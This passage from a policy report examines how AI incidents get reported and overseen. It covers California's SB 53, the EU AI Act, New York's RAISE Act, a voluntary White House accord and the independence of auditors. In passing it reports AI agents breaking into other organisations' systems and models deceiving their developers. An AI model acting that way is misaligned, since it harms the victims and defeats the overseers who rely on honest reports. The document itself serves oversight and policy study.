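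People affected by a failure need somewhere to report it. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has a portal where the public and developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Potential victims also need an address where others can warn them. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours because it arrived in an inbox for tips from the public. Government agencies and large online services could each publish a contact for AI incidents and have someone check it at weekends.

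Whoever receives these reports should warn others who might have the same problem, as NASA does with pilots' reports. An alert about agents posting on editable websites, for example, would not have needed to name OpenAI.

### Company misconduct

Better monitoring does little about misconduct by managers who control the monitoring. Duball notes that The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. If so, better detection would not have helped, because employees had already noticed the problem and needed someone with the power to act on it.

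Money for this kind of case should pay for legal advice for employees, compensation for those who lose their jobs or shares, and officials with enough technical knowledge to judge a report. Closing the gaps in whistleblower law would make this spending more effective. Independent investigators also need to be able to choose which records they read and interview staff without a manager present. OpenAI chose the first transcripts for METR's study, and the investigators had to ask for the rest.

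Some checks on companies need no special access. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's safety commitments with what the company had published. It concluded that OpenAI had not released promised risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and may have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such checks cost little and can reveal that a document is missing, but they can't establish whether a published document is true.

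### What companies must report by law

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, takes effect in 2027.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | No duty to publish |
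| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the EU's code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
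| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to publish individual reports |

A serious incident under the AI Act involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the two articles go to different parts of the European system, and nobody is required to combine them. Officials in one office could therefore miss a pattern that would be obvious from the two sets of reports together.

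California's definition is narrower. It covers death or injury caused by stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers, which is the only category that doesn't require harm.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another amendment replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. Cal OES states that large developers must send these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials therefore get regular information about models that outsiders cannot test, but it comes from the companies themselves.

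According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, an incident report under SB 53 must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not require the company to state who first noticed the incident, when they noticed it, or when anyone told the victims. Adding those three facts would take a company minutes. Officials could then learn who notices incidents and how long that takes, and begin to replace the invented probabilities above with real ones.

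Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced AI models that covers incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Reporting will be easier for developers if the states agree on one form.

### What companies have filed so far

The public knows very little about what companies have reported under these laws. The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a report on the German wiki, but has not confirmed when. California has not published a count of the reports.

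The Californian total may be very small, because the best-known incidents of 2026 fell outside the law. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the German wiki incident or the incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody was known to have died or been injured in these cases. A regulator that relied only on SB 53 reports would not have learned of any of them.

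Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says California should have kept his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required safety testing and certain audits, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 because he feared it would stifle innovation. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The public already knew about OpenAI's break-in by then, so a wider reporting duty would mainly reveal future incidents, including those at OpenAI's rivals.

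The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the limits of SB 53, arguing that the law addresses demonstrated risks, follows existing standards and will produce the information legislators need to refine it. The last argument is weak if the law produces hardly any reports. California could address the concern about burdens by keeping the list of companies short while requiring them to report more kinds of incident. An obvious addition would be an AI agent breaking into someone else's computer, which is no longer a hypothetical risk.

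Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Officials can't check companies' claims about incidents they never hear of.

### Overload, privacy and candour

Wider reporting duties would bring in more trivial reports. Suppose ten developers each filed 200 reports a month, and an analyst needed two hours for each. Reviewing them would take 4,000 hours a month, the work of about 29 full-time analysts, and cost around $2.9 million a year at $60 an hour. A state could afford that, but an office with three analysts could not keep up. Companies could report break-ins, injuries and deception within days and send only monthly totals for the rest. Officials would then request a sample of the reports behind those totals.

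Regulators also need companies to report usage and any changes in detection methods alongside incidents, because the number of incidents can rise while harm per use falls, as happened with chatbots and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues call such a trend "mitigating" and reserve "escalating" for when both use and harm per use are rising.

Privacy is a bigger problem for log retention than for incident reports, which rarely need to quote a user. A developer could delete ordinary chats early, keep flagged ones longer under restricted access, and let reviewers work on its premises. Early deletion would cause later searches to miss some misuse. That is a real loss, but a permanent archive of everyone's conversations would attract spies, thieves and governments.

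Some evidence supports the objection that publicity makes companies less candid. When eight states sued OpenAI in October, they used its own admissions about the Hugging Face attack, which gives other companies a reason to admit less. Aviation addressed this problem by keeping reports confidential and waiving penalties for honest mistakes.

But secrecy also means fewer discoveries. A confidential report to a regulator about the German wiki would not have led volunteers to look for OpenAI's agents on other websites. The anonymised annual summaries that California plans would arrive too late to help, and readers may guess the names anyway because so few developers are involved.

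A better compromise would treat each audience differently. Victims should hear within days, even if the company is still investigating. The regulator should receive the full account in confidence. The public should get a short notice within about a month, stating what happened, which system was involved, who noticed and whether the danger has passed. Companies that report promptly could face lower penalties, but those that wait for a journalist to call should get no reduction. Lower penalties would not protect companies from lawsuits by people they had harmed, so some lawyers would still advise against reporting.

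### The White House accord

The US government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a two-page voluntary accord. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

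The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create the internal team, engage the external auditor and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards within the company, and try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

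The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also arrive a month before the standards are due, so a company might ask its auditor to help write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns against this because a firm that helped design a company's controls can't be trusted to judge them objectively. Desai also objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could choose a narrow scope and present a favourable result as approval of the whole system. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from accreditation rules.

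*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". Rivals sometimes share what they find, as when OpenAI alerted Anthropic to the Kenyan campaign. But that case involved customer misuse, which embarrassed neither company. Clients and competitors together exposed fewer than 5% of the corporate frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

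According to Duball, Trump also argued that the models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. The difficulty is real, but the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a great deal in a few days, and the scope OpenAI set for their investigation limited them more than the models' complexity did.

The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that companies were already taking some of the steps promised in the accord or had promised them before. It quotes Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts the wisdom of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026)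 considers the accord a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves questions open. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Outside evaluation has critics beyond the accord. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The same doubt applies whenever the company under review sets the terms.

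An auditor that a company can dismiss is likely to be least useful when the company has something to hide, since auditors who expose a client's fraud often lose that client. AI companies could reduce this pressure by appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years, letting them take serious findings straight to a regulator, and publishing the reason whenever an auditor leaves early. Each audit report should list any records the auditor requested and the company refused to provide.
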